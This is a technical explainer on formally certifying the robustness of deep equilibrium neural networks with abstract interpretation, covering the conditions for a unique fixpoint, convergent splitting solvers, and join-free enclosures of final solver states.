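# Abstract interpretation of numerical fixpoint iterators for certifying neural networks

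## Fixpoint networks, perturbations and sound enclosures

Certifying a neural network means proving that it behaves as intended for every input in a given region, for example that an image classifier gives the same answer for every slightly altered copy of a picture. One way to do this is abstract interpretation, a method from program analysis that encloses all the inputs in a simple geometric shape, pushes the shape through the network step by step, and checks the shape that comes out. This works well for networks with a fixed list of steps, but some networks compute their output by running a numerical solver until its state stops changing, and the number of steps varies from input to input. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to such networks. Its central observation is that a proof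 about the output needs to cover only the solver's final states, not the intermediate ones.

### Networks that solve an equation

A feed-forward network is a fixed list of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An equilibrium network, or deep equilibrium model (DEQ), instead has one layer f that takes the input x and a current state z and returns a new state. The program applies f repeatedly, with the same x, until the state settles. A linear output layer then turns the settled state into one score per class.

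```
feed_forward(x):              equilibrium(x):
    s = layer_1(x)                z = 0
    s = layer_2(s)                repeat:
    ...                               z_old = z
    s = layer_L(s)                    z = f(x, z_old)
    return V·s + c                until z and z_old almost agree
                                  return V·z + c
```

A state z* with z* = f(x, z*) is a fixpoint of the layer, and a loop that searches for it is a fixpoint solver. For example, a network whose state is a single number might use f(x, z) = ReLU(z/2 + x). For x = 1, the loop starts at 0 and moves through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 towards 2, halving the remaining distance at each step. For any positive x, the fixpoint is 2x. The hidden state is therefore a function of the input, as in any other network, but the code defines that function only through an equation, which the loop must solve for each input. How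 long this takes depends on how much the layer reduces the distance between states and on the difficulty of the input, as *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes.

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) introduced the design in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. Other researchers had already shown that a text model could reuse the same weights in every layer and still compete with the best models of the day. Bai and colleagues observed that the state of such a model changes less and less with each further layer, so they solved for the fixpoint z directly by applying a root-finding routine to the equation f(x, z) − z = 0. Training an ordinary deep network requires storing the values of every layer, whereas the gradient at a fixpoint can be computed from the final state alone. This reduced memory use by up to 88 percent in their language-modelling experiments, with accuracy on par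 with layered models or slightly better. They observed that their solver converges but did not prove it in general. Certification requires a guarantee, so Müller and colleagues use a restricted kind of equilibrium network, the monDEQ, whose weights ensure exactly one fixpoint for each input.

Equilibrium models have since spread well beyond text. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) lists image segmentation, generative modelling, inverse problems and graph networks among the applications. It introduces a variant whose solver can run backwards, which yields exact gradients. With 5 million parameters, this variant matched the accuracy of ResNet-101, a conventional network with 40 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *i-DEQ* (2026) is an equilibrium model for restoring damaged images. In the language model of *Solve the Loop*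 (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), a transformer produces an initial output and a smaller network refines it until it stops changing. The 770-million-parameter model outperformed a conventional transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as much text.

Looped language models, which run a shared block of layers several times before predicting the next word, are a borderline case of fixpoint networks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that these loops frequently settle, with each layer in the block reaching its own fixpoint. Researchers disagree about whether they should. According to Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, one camp keeps the number of loops small and fixed, while the other trains for fixpoints and uses many more loops. In their experiments, storing only the final state's data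 for earlier words saved memory and did little harm once states had settled. But in a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained at a single depth, it reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 50.6 to 21.2 percent. Huang and colleagues count approximately stationary states as fixpoints, whereas certification proofs concern exact fixpoints.

A small loop can match a much larger network because a simple update rule can have a complicated fixpoint. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1/x, which an ordinary network approximates badly near zero, where the function is arbitrarily steep. The update y ← y − η(xy − 1), with a constant η between 0 and 1, uses only multiplication and subtraction, and it converges to 1/x for x between 0 and 1. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηx. With η = 0.5, halving the error takes one pass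 at x = 1 and 14 passes at x = 0.1.

This complicates certification, because neighbouring inputs can need different numbers of passes, and a simple-looking layer can define an output that changes sharply with the input. Liu and colleagues advise against weights that force the output to change slowly everywhere, since this limits what the model can express. But networks with such weights are the easiest to certify, so there is a trade-off between expressive power and ease of proof.

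### The robustness property

Take an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c. A certification problem has two parts, a precondition that fixes which inputs the proof must cover and a postcondition that fixes what must hold for their outputs. In the standard case the precondition is

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

which says that no coordinate of x′ differs from the same coordinate of x by more than ε. The set of all such x′ is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. For a greyscale image with brightness between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel become lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, each one independently of the rest. The postcondition says that class c still scores highest: if h is the network, then h_c(x′) − h_j(x′) > 0 for every other class j. A certificate is a proof that every input in the ball satisfies the postcondition.

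The property is local because it concerns only one ball around one image. A property covering all images would be more useful, but Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that such global properties are hard to formulate in vision and language because an individual pixel or word fragment has no clear meaning of its own.

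Testing cannot produce a certificate, because a ball contains far too many inputs. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel could take just two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to try. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) considers a perturbation in which only the 84 brightest pixels of one digit may become brighter, which still allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ images at 64-bit precision.

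Attacks search more cleverly, typically by following the gradient of the network's scores towards an input in the ball that the network gets wrong, called an adversarial example. If an attack finds one, the network is not robust on that ball. If it finds none, the network may still not be robust, since a different attack might have succeeded.

Robustness can in principle be decided exactly for some networks, but the problem is NP-complete even for feed-forward ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. Most verifiers for large networks therefore sometimes fail to certify a true property, though they never certify a false one.

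### Shapes that stand for sets

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to reason about all runs of a program at once. The idea is to replace sets that are too large to list by shapes that a computer can store. A family of such shapes is an abstract domain. The set of points that a shape S stands for is its concretisation, written γ(S). For each program step f, the designer of the analysis supplies an abstract transformer f#, a rule that takes a shape and returns a shape. The transformer is sound if it never leaves out a result:

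for every point s in γ(S), the point f(s) lies in γ(f#(S)).

The returned shape may be larger than necessary. It may never be too small.

Composing sound transformers preserves soundness, so if every layer has one, running them in order yields a shape that contains every output reachable from the starting shape. If this final shape lies entirely inside the postcondition, the network has the property. If part of it lies outside, some input may violate the property, or the shape may include outputs that never occur, and we cannot determine which from the analysis alone. The method is incomplete because these extra outputs can prevent it from proving a property that holds.

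How often it fails depends on the shapes. A box gives each coordinate its own interval. A zonotope is a centre plus multiples of error terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which ranges between −1 and 1. Two coordinates of a zonotope can share an error term, in which case they vary together.

Gehr and colleagues show the difference on a very small layer. Its affine part (the matrix multiplication) is y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂, and the inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Suppose the aim is to prove that y₁ ≥ −2. This is true, since the lowest value of y₁ for these inputs is −1.

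In the smallest box around the four points, x₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. To bound y₁ from below, the box transformer pairs the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, which gives 2·0 − 3 = −3. None of the four points has these coordinates, but the box includes them, so the proof fails.

Now enclose the same points in the zonotope

x₁ = 1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂,  x₂ = 2 + ½e₁ + ½e₃.

The shared term e₁ records that the two coordinates tend to be large together. Substituting into the affine map gives

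y₁ = 2(1 + ½e₁ + ½e₂) − (2 + ½e₁ + ½e₃) = ½e₁ + e₂ − ½e₃.

Half of the e₁ contribution has cancelled, and the lowest possible value is −½ − 1 − ½ = −2. The proof goes through.

The layer still has to apply ReLU, and here the zonotope loses its exactness. An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope without any error, whereas ReLU folds it, and the folded shape is in general no longer a zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the fold in a parallelogram. If y ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, they compute λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and replace ReLU(y) by

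λy + μ + μ·e_new,

where e_new is a fresh error term. For y₁ the range runs from −2 to 2, so λ and μ are both ½, and the result is ½ + ¼e₁ + ½e₂ − ¼e₃ + ½e₄. The second coordinate is always positive and passes through unchanged.

| Enclosure | Range of y₁ | Range of ReLU(y₁) |
|---|---|---|
| The four points themselves | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Box | −3 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope | −2 to 2 | −1 to 2 |

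In the last column, the zonotope reaches down to −1, so it cannot prove that ReLU's output is never negative. The box can, because its transformer cuts the interval off at zero. Zonotopes usually give tighter results than boxes, but not for every property.

In the robustness problem the starting set is a ball, and an ℓ∞ ball is itself a box. A zonotope with one error term per pixel also represents it exactly, so neither domain has an advantage at the start. For example, the ball with centre (1, 2) and radius 1 is x₁ = 1 + e₁ and x₂ = 2 + e₂. After the same affine map, both domains give the range −3 to 3 for y₁ and 1 to 3 for y₂. If the next layer adds y₁ and y₂, the intervals alone give a sum between −2 and 6. The zonotope has y₁ = 2e₁ − e₂ and y₂ = 2 + e₂, so e₂ cancels and the sum is 2 + 2e₁, which ranges from 0 to 4. This range is exact, because y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁. An equilibrium network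 applies the same layer to its state many times, so such losses of precision can accumulate.

### What a fixed number of layers made easy

AI2 (Gehr et al., 2018) was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional networks, and it proved robustness properties of networks with up to 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with 1,200 neurons or more, it finished within minutes, where the exact solver Reluplex took hours. It proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes. DeepZ (Singh et al., 2018), which is built around the ReLU rule above, proved 97 percent of the robustness properties at ε = 0.1 on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, in 133 seconds on average. That network was trained to make such proofs succeed, so the 97 percent figure does not carry over to networks in general.

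DeepPoly followed in 2019. It gives each neuron an interval and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper, in terms of earlier neurons. In the worked example of Singh and colleagues, a network with two inputs has one output between 1 and 5.5 and another between 0 and 2. Because these intervals overlap, they cannot show that the first output is always larger. The linear bounds prove it by expressing the first output as x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and the second as x₁₀. The difference is x₉ + 1, which is always positive because x₉ is never negative. Later domains in this family scale to networks with up to a million neurons or with more than 100 layers, according to Singh, Laurel and colleagues.

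All these systems analyse programs without loops. For a network with L layers, the analysis applies L transformers once each, in order, and then compares the last shape with the postcondition. It needs no stopping criterion, and every input in the ball takes the same number of steps.

An equilibrium network offers neither convenience. A shape can contain some states that have converged and others that are still changing. Stopping after a fixed number of passes is unsound, as the one-number network from earlier shows. Let x range from 0.9 to 1.1 in f(x, z) = ReLU(z/2 + x). After three passes from zero, the state is 1.75x, so its tightest sound enclosure runs from 1.575 to 1.925. The fixpoints are 2x, which range from 1.8 to 2.2. The enclosure misses more than half of that range, so any certificate based on it would be unsound.

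## Checking that the network and its solver qualify

Müller and colleagues require that every input have exactly one fixpoint and that the solver provably converge to it. They need both conditions to reason about the fixpoints themselves rather than a fixed number of passes. Checking these conditions is the first practical step in certifying an equilibrium network.

### What fails without each condition

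For a positive input x, the function f(x, z) = ReLU(2z − x) has two fixpoints, z = 0 and z = x. A loop that starts at either one stays there, so the output depends on the starting state as well as on the input. An analysis can also miss one of the fixpoints. The certifier of Müller and colleagues looks for a shape that one solver step maps into itself. If x ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, one step maps every point in the interval [0, 0.4] to 0. The interval passes the test, but the second fixpoint, near 1, lies outside it.

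For positive x, the layer f(x, z) = ReLU(x − 4z) has exactly one fixpoint, z = x/5, but a loop that starts at 0 never reaches it. The state alternates between x and ReLU(−3x) = 0, so a program running this loop either never stops or returns whichever of the two it holds at its iteration limit. A certificate about x/5 would be correct for the fixpoint equation but wouldn't apply to the program's output. Replacing the solver would fix this without any change to the network.

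### Weights that guarantee one fixpoint

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, introduced the monDEQ. Its layer is

f(x, z) = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b).

There is no restriction on U and b, but W has the form

W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, ᵀ marks the transpose, and m is a positive number fixed before training. P and Q can be any square matrices, so training can adjust them freely without leaving the permitted class. They can also be convolutions, which extends the construction to image networks.

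This form makes I − W strongly monotone, which means that vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v. To see why, multiply out:

vᵀ(I − W)v = m‖v‖² + ‖Pv‖² − vᵀQv + vᵀQᵀv.

The last two terms cancel because a number equals its own transpose, and ‖Pv‖² is never negative. Conversely, every W for which I − W is strongly monotone with parameter m has this form for some P and Q.

Strong monotonicity implies that each input x has at most one fixpoint. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are both fixpoints for x, and let d = z₁ − z₂. The inputs to ReLU then differ by Wd, and its outputs differ by d. In each coordinate, ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so dᵢ² ≤ dᵢ(Wd)ᵢ. Summing over the coordinates gives ‖d‖² ≤ dᵀWd, or dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ 0. But strong monotonicity makes the left side at least m‖d‖², so d must be zero.

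The parameter m is also a safety margin. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) considers monDEQs with weights rounded to fewer bits. If rounding changes W by a matrix E, the margin falls to m − ‖E‖ at worst, where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, so the rounded network still qualifies if ‖E‖ is smaller than m. Winston and Kolter used m = 1 throughout and found that accuracy was not sensitive to m between 0.01 and 1.

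### Solvers that reach the fixpoint

The fixpoint equation has a linear part, (I − W)z − (Ux + b), and a part that comes from ReLU. Splitting methods handle these separately. Forward-backward splitting repeats the update

z ← ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)),

which moves only a fraction α of the way towards the layer's value before applying ReLU. With α = 1 it is f itself.

Let L = ‖I − W‖, and take two states that differ by d. Just before ReLU, their squared distance after one step is

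‖d − α(I − W)d‖² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖d‖²,

and ReLU cannot increase it. The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when

0 < α < 2m/L².

For such α, each update shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed ratio. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the update therefore has exactly one fixpoint and converges to it from any start. This point is also a fixpoint of f, so f has at least one. To see why, note that the update leaves a positive coordinate of z unchanged only if it equals the same coordinate of Wz + Ux + b, and leaves a zero coordinate unchanged only if the same coordinate of Wz + Ux + b is zero or negative.

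For the layer ReLU(x − 4z), m and L are both 5, so α must be below 0.4. With x = 1 and α = 0.1, the state moves through 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 towards the fixpoint 0.2. With α = 0.4, it alternates between 0 and 0.4 forever. So the inequality must be strict, as in the appendix of Winston and Kolter, although their main text allows equality.

This also explains why iterating f directly may fail. Strong monotonicity limits how far W can push a difference between states in its own direction, but not how far it can push the difference backwards or sideways. The term −PᵀP can push it far backwards, and Q − Qᵀ can push it far sideways. Either term can increase L without changing m, until α = 1 is far outside the permitted range. The two-neuron example of Müller and colleagues fails in this way, and iterating f alternates between (0, 0) and (0.7, 0.3). The limit on α there is 8/26, or about 0.31. They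 print half that value, but their choice of α = 0.1 is below both.

The permitted steps can be very small in trained networks. For an 87-neuron digit classifier, Müller and colleagues give a step-size limit of 0.0125. With forward-backward splitting alone, their certifier worked on this network only with steps above the limit, so they marked the results as lacking a formal guarantee. Winston and Kolter observed that L grows during training, so a step size that is valid early on may be too large for the finished network.

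Peaceman-Rachford splitting avoids the limit. It carries an auxiliary variable u alongside z and solves the linear part exactly in each step:

```
V = inverse of (I + α(I − W))
z = 0, u = 0
repeat until z settles:
    u_half = 2z − u
    z_half = V·(u_half + α(Ux + b))
    u = 2·z_half − u_half
    z = ReLU(u)
```

If I − W is strongly monotone, this iteration converges for every positive α. For ReLU(x − 4z) with x = 1 and α = 1, where iterating f directly cycles, the sequence for z starts 0.333, 0.111, 0.259 and converges to 0.2. Implementations should follow the pseudocode in Winston and Kolter rather than the displayed formula, which has a minus sign before α(Ux + b) and would solve for the wrong input.

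The computation needed to find the inverse V grows with the cube of the number of neurons in a dense network, but the program computes V once and reuses it for every step and every input. Where ReLU returns zero, the auxiliary variable u converges to α times the value of Wz + Ux + b, so changing α during a run changes the value u converges to, but not the value z converges to.

*Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) gives convergence rates for both methods. With α = m/L², a forward-backward step multiplies the error by at most √(1 − m²/L²). With α = 1/L, a Peaceman-Rachford step multiplies the error in u by at most √(1 − m/L). If L is ten times m, these bounds guarantee that the error halves within about 138 forward-backward steps or 14 Peaceman-Rachford steps.

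Slow convergence also makes the stopping test less informative. If each step shrinks distances by a factor κ, and one more step would move the state by r, the state can still be as far as r/(1 − κ) from the fixpoint. For κ = 0.995 and r = 0.001, that distance is 0.2.

Weights that guarantee a unique fixpoint do not help if the solver is not guaranteed to converge to it. Winston and Kolter trained equilibrium networks with Broyden's method, a general root-finding routine that Bai and colleagues had used. Training diverged within a few epochs with both unrestricted and monDEQ weights, even with up to 300 solver iterations per input.

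### Which activations qualify

The uniqueness proof used only two facts about ReLU, that it never decreases and that it never enlarges the difference between two inputs. The proof therefore also covers any activation that acts on each coordinate separately and has slopes between 0 and 1, including tanh, the sigmoid and softplus. GELU, a common choice in transformers, does not qualify because it decreases over part of the negative range. Attention and layer normalisation mix coordinates, so the proof does not cover them either.

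Both splitting methods need a change for activations other than ReLU. Their last operation is a proximal operator, which maps v to the z that minimises ½‖v − z‖² + αh(z) for some convex penalty h. For ReLU, h is zero on non-negative states and infinite elsewhere, so α has no effect. For tanh, the operator depends on α and equals tanh only when α = 1. An implementation that replaces ReLU with tanh in the updates above would therefore generally converge to the wrong state.

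### Other routes to the guarantee

Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, use a condition that is easy to read off the matrix. There must be positive weights η₁, …, ηₙ such that, for every row i,

Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ηⱼ/ηᵢ)|Wᵢⱼ| < 1.

The largest of these row values is the weighted ℓ∞ matrix measure of W. Off-diagonal entries count by their size, but diagonal entries keep their sign, so a large negative diagonal entry helps. The matching solver averages the old state with the layer's output:

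z ← (1 − α)z + αf(x, z).

The update converges for every positive α up to 1/(1 + a), where −a is the most negative diagonal entry of W, or a = 0 if W has no negative diagonal entry. It applies the activation unchanged, so tanh needs no special treatment. The same condition gives an alternative way to compute certificates.

Neither this condition nor the monDEQ condition implies the other, and both admit layers that are not contractions, meaning layers that do not shrink all distances. Three small weight matrices show the difference:

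| Condition | W = −4 | W = [0, −5; 5, 0] | W = [0, 3; 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖ < 1, so f is a contraction | no | no | no |
| I − W strongly monotone | yes | yes | no |
| ℓ∞ matrix measure below 1 for some weights | yes | no | yes |

The monDEQ condition can be relaxed too. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) measures monotonicity with a weighted inner product, which gives a larger class of networks with a unique fixpoint. With suitable weights, the third matrix also meets this relaxed condition.

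Another option is to make the layer a contraction, so that plain iteration of f converges. Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, do this for an image network that processes several resolutions at once. They bound how much each operation can enlarge the difference between two inputs, then combine the bounds into one constant for the whole layer, which must be below 1. Group normalisation can enlarge differences the most, by more than 300-fold with typical settings, because it divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero. They therefore subtract the mean but leave out the division. They also scale down ReLU, cap the convolution weights and replace sums with weighted averages.

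The guarantee reduces accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the original network scored 93.23 percent. The redesigned one scored 90.47 percent with a constant of 0.03, and its solver needed 2 iterations instead of 18. With a constant of 14.43 it scored 93.73 percent, but without the guarantee. Sato and Iiduka write that a unique fixpoint is guaranteed only for contractions, but the table shows that being a contraction is sufficient, not necessary.

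### Networks that do not qualify

Most equilibrium networks come with no such proof. For example, McCallum and colleagues' convergence theorem for their recent reversible models assumes that the layer is a contraction, but they describe no constraint that would enforce this in the networks they trained. Training without such a constraint is attractive because one of their models reached 89.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 170,000 parameters, compared with 89.0 percent for a monDEQ with a million.

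McCallum and colleagues treat the sequence of solver steps as the model, which suggests an alternative. If the deployed program always runs the same number of steps, it is a layered network with repeated weights, and the methods for layered networks apply. If it can stop early, the analysis has to cover every step at which it might stop.

Networks with several equilibria are harder, because the equation alone does not determine the output. The example in Borisevich is a single neuron with z = tanh(2z + x), which has three equilibria for every x between about −0.53 and 0.53. Continuation selects one of them. It starts from an input with a known equilibrium, changes the input gradually, and follows the equilibrium as it moves. The basic theorem assumes that:

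- the layer is twice continuously differentiable, which excludes ReLU;
- the user supplies the starting equilibrium and a bounded region around it, and no equilibrium touches the region's boundary at any point of the input path;
- at every equilibrium in the region, the matrix I − J is invertible, where J is the derivative of the layer with respect to the state, and there are known bounds on the size of the inverse and on how fast the equation changes along the path.

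Exactly one branch then continues from the start of the path to its end. To compute this branch to a guaranteed accuracy, the user must also supply a tube around it in which the inverse and the second derivatives stay bounded, and must control rounding errors.

These assumptions fail at a fold, where two equilibria merge and I − J stops being invertible. A second theorem covers continuation through simple folds, using a method that follows the curve of equilibria and lets the input reverse direction. The theorem requires a bound on the curve's length, a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the combined derivative in state and input, and a bracket that isolates the requested endpoint. In a numerical run on the tanh neuron, this method passed two folds and reached z ≈ 0.788 at x = −0.51. Sweeping the input straight to −0.51 from the same start ended at z ≈ −0.986, which also satisfies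 the equation. A tiny residual means that a state is close to solving the equation, but it doesn't identify which branch the state belongs to. The run used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so it illustrates the method but is not certified.

Borisevich proved much of this in the proof-checking language Lean, including the step-by-step tracker, the local certificates, and the geometric and algorithmic core of the fold theorem. The automatic assembly of a whole path from local certificates is proved only on paper, as are the bounds on total computation and the links to other solver classes. The Lean proofs establish what follows from the assumptions, but the user still has to show that a particular network meets them.

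Even then, the result covers only the equilibria along one path of inputs, not those for every input in a ball. Continuation can therefore establish which equilibrium a program computes, but it does not replace a certifier that covers a region of inputs.

### Checklist

1. Write the layer as an activation applied to Wz + Ux + b, and check that the activation acts on each coordinate separately with slopes between 0 and 1. If the layer does not have this form, look for a proof that the whole layer is a contraction.
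2. Using the deployed weights, after any rounding, compute the smallest eigenvalue of I − (W + Wᵀ)/2. If it is positive, use it as m. Otherwise, try the matrix-measure condition.
3. Choose a solver that matches the condition. For forward-backward splitting, compute L from the final weights and keep α strictly below 2m/L². For Peaceman-Rachford splitting, fix any positive α.
4. Check that the deployed program runs until it converges, and bound how far from the fixpoint it can stop.
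5. If no condition holds, do not rely on convergence for a sample of inputs, since it proves nothing about the rest of the ball.

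## Bounding the loop's final states instead of all its states

Once a network and its solver qualify, the certifier has to find one shape that contains the fixpoints of all inputs in the ball. Program analysts have had a general method for loops since the 1970s, but it encloses every state the loop passes through. Müller and colleagues use the solver's convergence to leave out the intermediate states.

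### How program analysis handles a loop

Cousot and Cousot (1992), in *Comparing the Galois Connection and Widening/Narrowing Approaches to Abstract Interpretation*, explain the standard method with a small counting program:

```
i = 1
while i <= 100:
    i = i + 1
```

Which values can i have when the loop body starts? The value 1 is possible because the program starts there. If a value is possible, so is the next one, provided it passes the test i ≤ 100. The set X of possible values therefore satisfies X = F(X), where

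F(X) = ({1} ∪ {i + 1 : i in X}) ∩ {i : i ≤ 100}.

The set of all integers up to 100 also satisfies this equation, but most of those values never occur. The values that do occur form the smallest solution, {1, …, 100}, which is the least fixpoint of F under set inclusion. By Kleene's theorem, it is the union of the sets obtained by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set.

An analyser does the same with shapes. The join of two shapes, written ⊔, is a shape that encloses both. For a loop with body f, Kleene iteration computes

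Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ⊔ f#(Sₙ₋₁)

and stops when Sₙ is no larger than Sₙ₋₁. The counting program produces the intervals [1, 1], [1, 2] and so on up to [1, 100]. This takes a hundred rounds, and for a loop that never ends the intervals could grow forever.

The final shape is an invariant. It contains the starting state, and the loop body maps it into itself, so no run can leave it. Any shape with these two properties is sound, even if a smaller one exists. An analyser may therefore guess a large shape and check that it has both properties.

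Widening is a rule for making such guesses. If a bound has moved since the last round, the usual widening for intervals replaces it with infinity. After [1, 1] and [1, 2], it jumps to [1, +∞], and the next round shows that this is an invariant. Any widening operator must return a shape that covers both of its arguments and must make every growing sequence stop after finitely many rounds.

Narrowing then recovers some of the lost precision. Applying F to [1, +∞] gives [1, 100], because the loop's test excludes everything above 100. The usual narrowing for intervals replaces only infinite bounds, so it accepts 100 as the new upper bound. Cousot and Cousot prove that no finite family of shapes can replace widening and narrowing without losing precision. A loop that counts from m to n needs the interval [m, n], and there are infinitely many such intervals.

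Unrolling postpones the joins. If the analyser can show that the loop does not exit during its first k passes, it can treat those passes like the layers of a feed-forward network and start joining only after them.

The standard method can also bound a loop's final states, by keeping only the states in the invariant that satisfy the exit test. Cousot (1998) does this for a loop that counts to 1000. At the head of the loop, x ranges from 1 to 1000, and the loop exits when x ≥ 1000. Only 1000 meets both conditions, so the analysis finds the final value exactly. This depends on an exit test that the abstract domain can express precisely.

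### Two meanings of "fixpoint"

A solver's fixpoint is a single state, but in program analysis the word means a set of states that one round of the analysis leaves unchanged. Calling this set an invariant avoids confusing the two, which can differ greatly.

For the earlier one-number network f(x, z) = ReLU(z/2 + x), with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and a loop that starts at z = 0, the fixpoints range from 1.8 to 2.2. The smallest closed invariant interval runs from 0 to 2.2, which is more than five times as wide.

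### Why the standard method suits solvers badly

Müller and colleagues give three reasons for this imprecision. One is that a user of a solver wants only the final state, but an invariant must also contain the starting state and every state in between.

*Acceleration of the Abstract Fixpoint Computation in Numerical Program Analysis* (Bouissou, Seladji and Chapoutot, 2012) analyses a loop that repeatedly applies a contracting linear map to three variables, one of which, x₃, starts between 1 and 20. Kleene iteration with intervals takes 127 rounds and returns −4.72 to 20 for x₃. The upper bound of 20 comes from the starting values, which the joins never discard. Solving the loop's equations directly shows that x₃ always settles between 0 and 0.7.

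For other programs, the early states matter. *Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (Goubault and Putot, 2008) studies a digital filter that computes each output from its two previous outputs and its three latest inputs, where every input is an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. If the analysis tracks the filter pass by pass with zonotopes and no joins, the range of the output settles at −1.091 to 2.757. But the output can reach 2.824 on the eighth pass and −1.121 on the thirteenth, so the settled range is not an invariant. Goubault and Putot therefore extend zonotopes with a join. Joining zonotopes is harder than joining intervals, because two zonotopes generally have many minimal enclosures and no single smallest one. A certifier for solvers can do without joins if it has some other proof that its last shape contains the final states, but it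 is not enough that the range appears to have settled.

The exit test is another problem. With a tolerance of 0.001, the loop of the one-number network stops when |z − z_old| < 0.001. Since z = z_old/2 + x, this means |z_old − 2x| < 0.002, so the test holds only when z_old is close to the fixpoint 2x. For one number, an analyser could solve this inequality and get a very tight bound. With hundreds of neurons, the same calculation amounts to solving the fixpoint equation for a whole region of inputs, which is the original problem.

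An analyser that only compares the intervals for z and z_old gets a much less precise result. The first three passes give [0.9, 1.1], [1.35, 1.65] and [1.575, 1.925]. After each of the first two passes, the new interval is clearly separate from the old one, so the loop cannot have stopped and unrolling is valid. After the third pass, the intervals overlap. From then on, the analyser must allow for an exit and join the intervals, and its result approaches [1.575, 2.2]. Unrolling removes the worst of the error, but the lower bound is still well below 1.8.

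The standard method also does not use convergence. With plain widening, the upper bound of the one-number network jumps to infinity, and narrowing cannot lower it because half of infinity plus 1.1 is still infinite. The counting program had a test that supplied the bound 100, but here only the solver's mathematics guarantees that the state stays bounded.

Bouissou and colleagues ran into the same problem. Plain widening gave unbounded intervals for all three variables of their contracting loop. Widening that tries powers of two before infinity gave −16 to 16 for x₁ and x₂, and narrowing then took 99 rounds to reach the result of plain Kleene iteration. Their remedy extrapolates the sequence of interval bounds to predict its limit and uses the prediction as a candidate invariant, which reduces the 127 rounds to 17. A wrong prediction slows the analysis but does not make the result unsound,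 because the analyser still checks the final shape. However, the result still encloses all the states, including the starting ones.

### Containment without joins

Let X be a shape that encloses the inputs, g one step of the solver, and g# a sound abstract transformer for it. Müller and colleagues drop the join and compute

Sₙ₊₁ = g#(X, Sₙ)

until Sₙ₊₁ lies inside Sₙ. By their Theorem 3.1, Sₙ₊₁ then contains the fixpoint of every input in X. The proof follows a single run of the solver:

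1. Choose any input x in X and any state s in Sₙ.
2. Because g# is sound, the next state g(x, s) lies in Sₙ₊₁. Because Sₙ₊₁ lies inside Sₙ, this state is also in Sₙ.
3. The same argument applies to the next state and to every one after it, so the run never leaves Sₙ₊₁.
4. The solver converges, so the run approaches the fixpoint for x.
5. The shape Sₙ₊₁ is closed, which means that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its points. The fixpoint therefore lies in Sₙ₊₁.

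The proof does not use the deployed program's initial state, which may lie outside Sₙ. A standard invariant would have to include that state.

In the one-number network, the analysis can start from the interval [1.5, 2.5]. One abstract step halves it and adds [0.9, 1.1], which gives [1.65, 2.35]. This lies inside [1.5, 2.5], so a single step is enough to show that every fixpoint is between 1.65 and 2.35, without using the exit test.

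The theorem assumes closedness to rule out cases like the update z ← z/2 on the half-open interval 0 < z ≤ 1. One step maps this interval to 0 < z ≤ ½, which lies inside it, but both intervals omit the fixpoint 0. Boxes and zonotopes with finite bounds are always closed. Uniqueness rules out a second fixpoint elsewhere, like the one for ReLU(2z − x). Müller and colleagues also ask for convergence "in finitely many steps", but their definition requires only that the solver come within any given distance of the fixpoint after finitely many steps, not that it reach the fixpoint exactly.

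The two splitting methods for monDEQs converge from every starting state, so the analysis can begin with any non-empty shape. If a solver converges only from certain states, the first shape S₀ must contain one of them. By soundness, Sₙ then contains the state the solver reaches in n steps from that starting state, which can serve as s in the proof.

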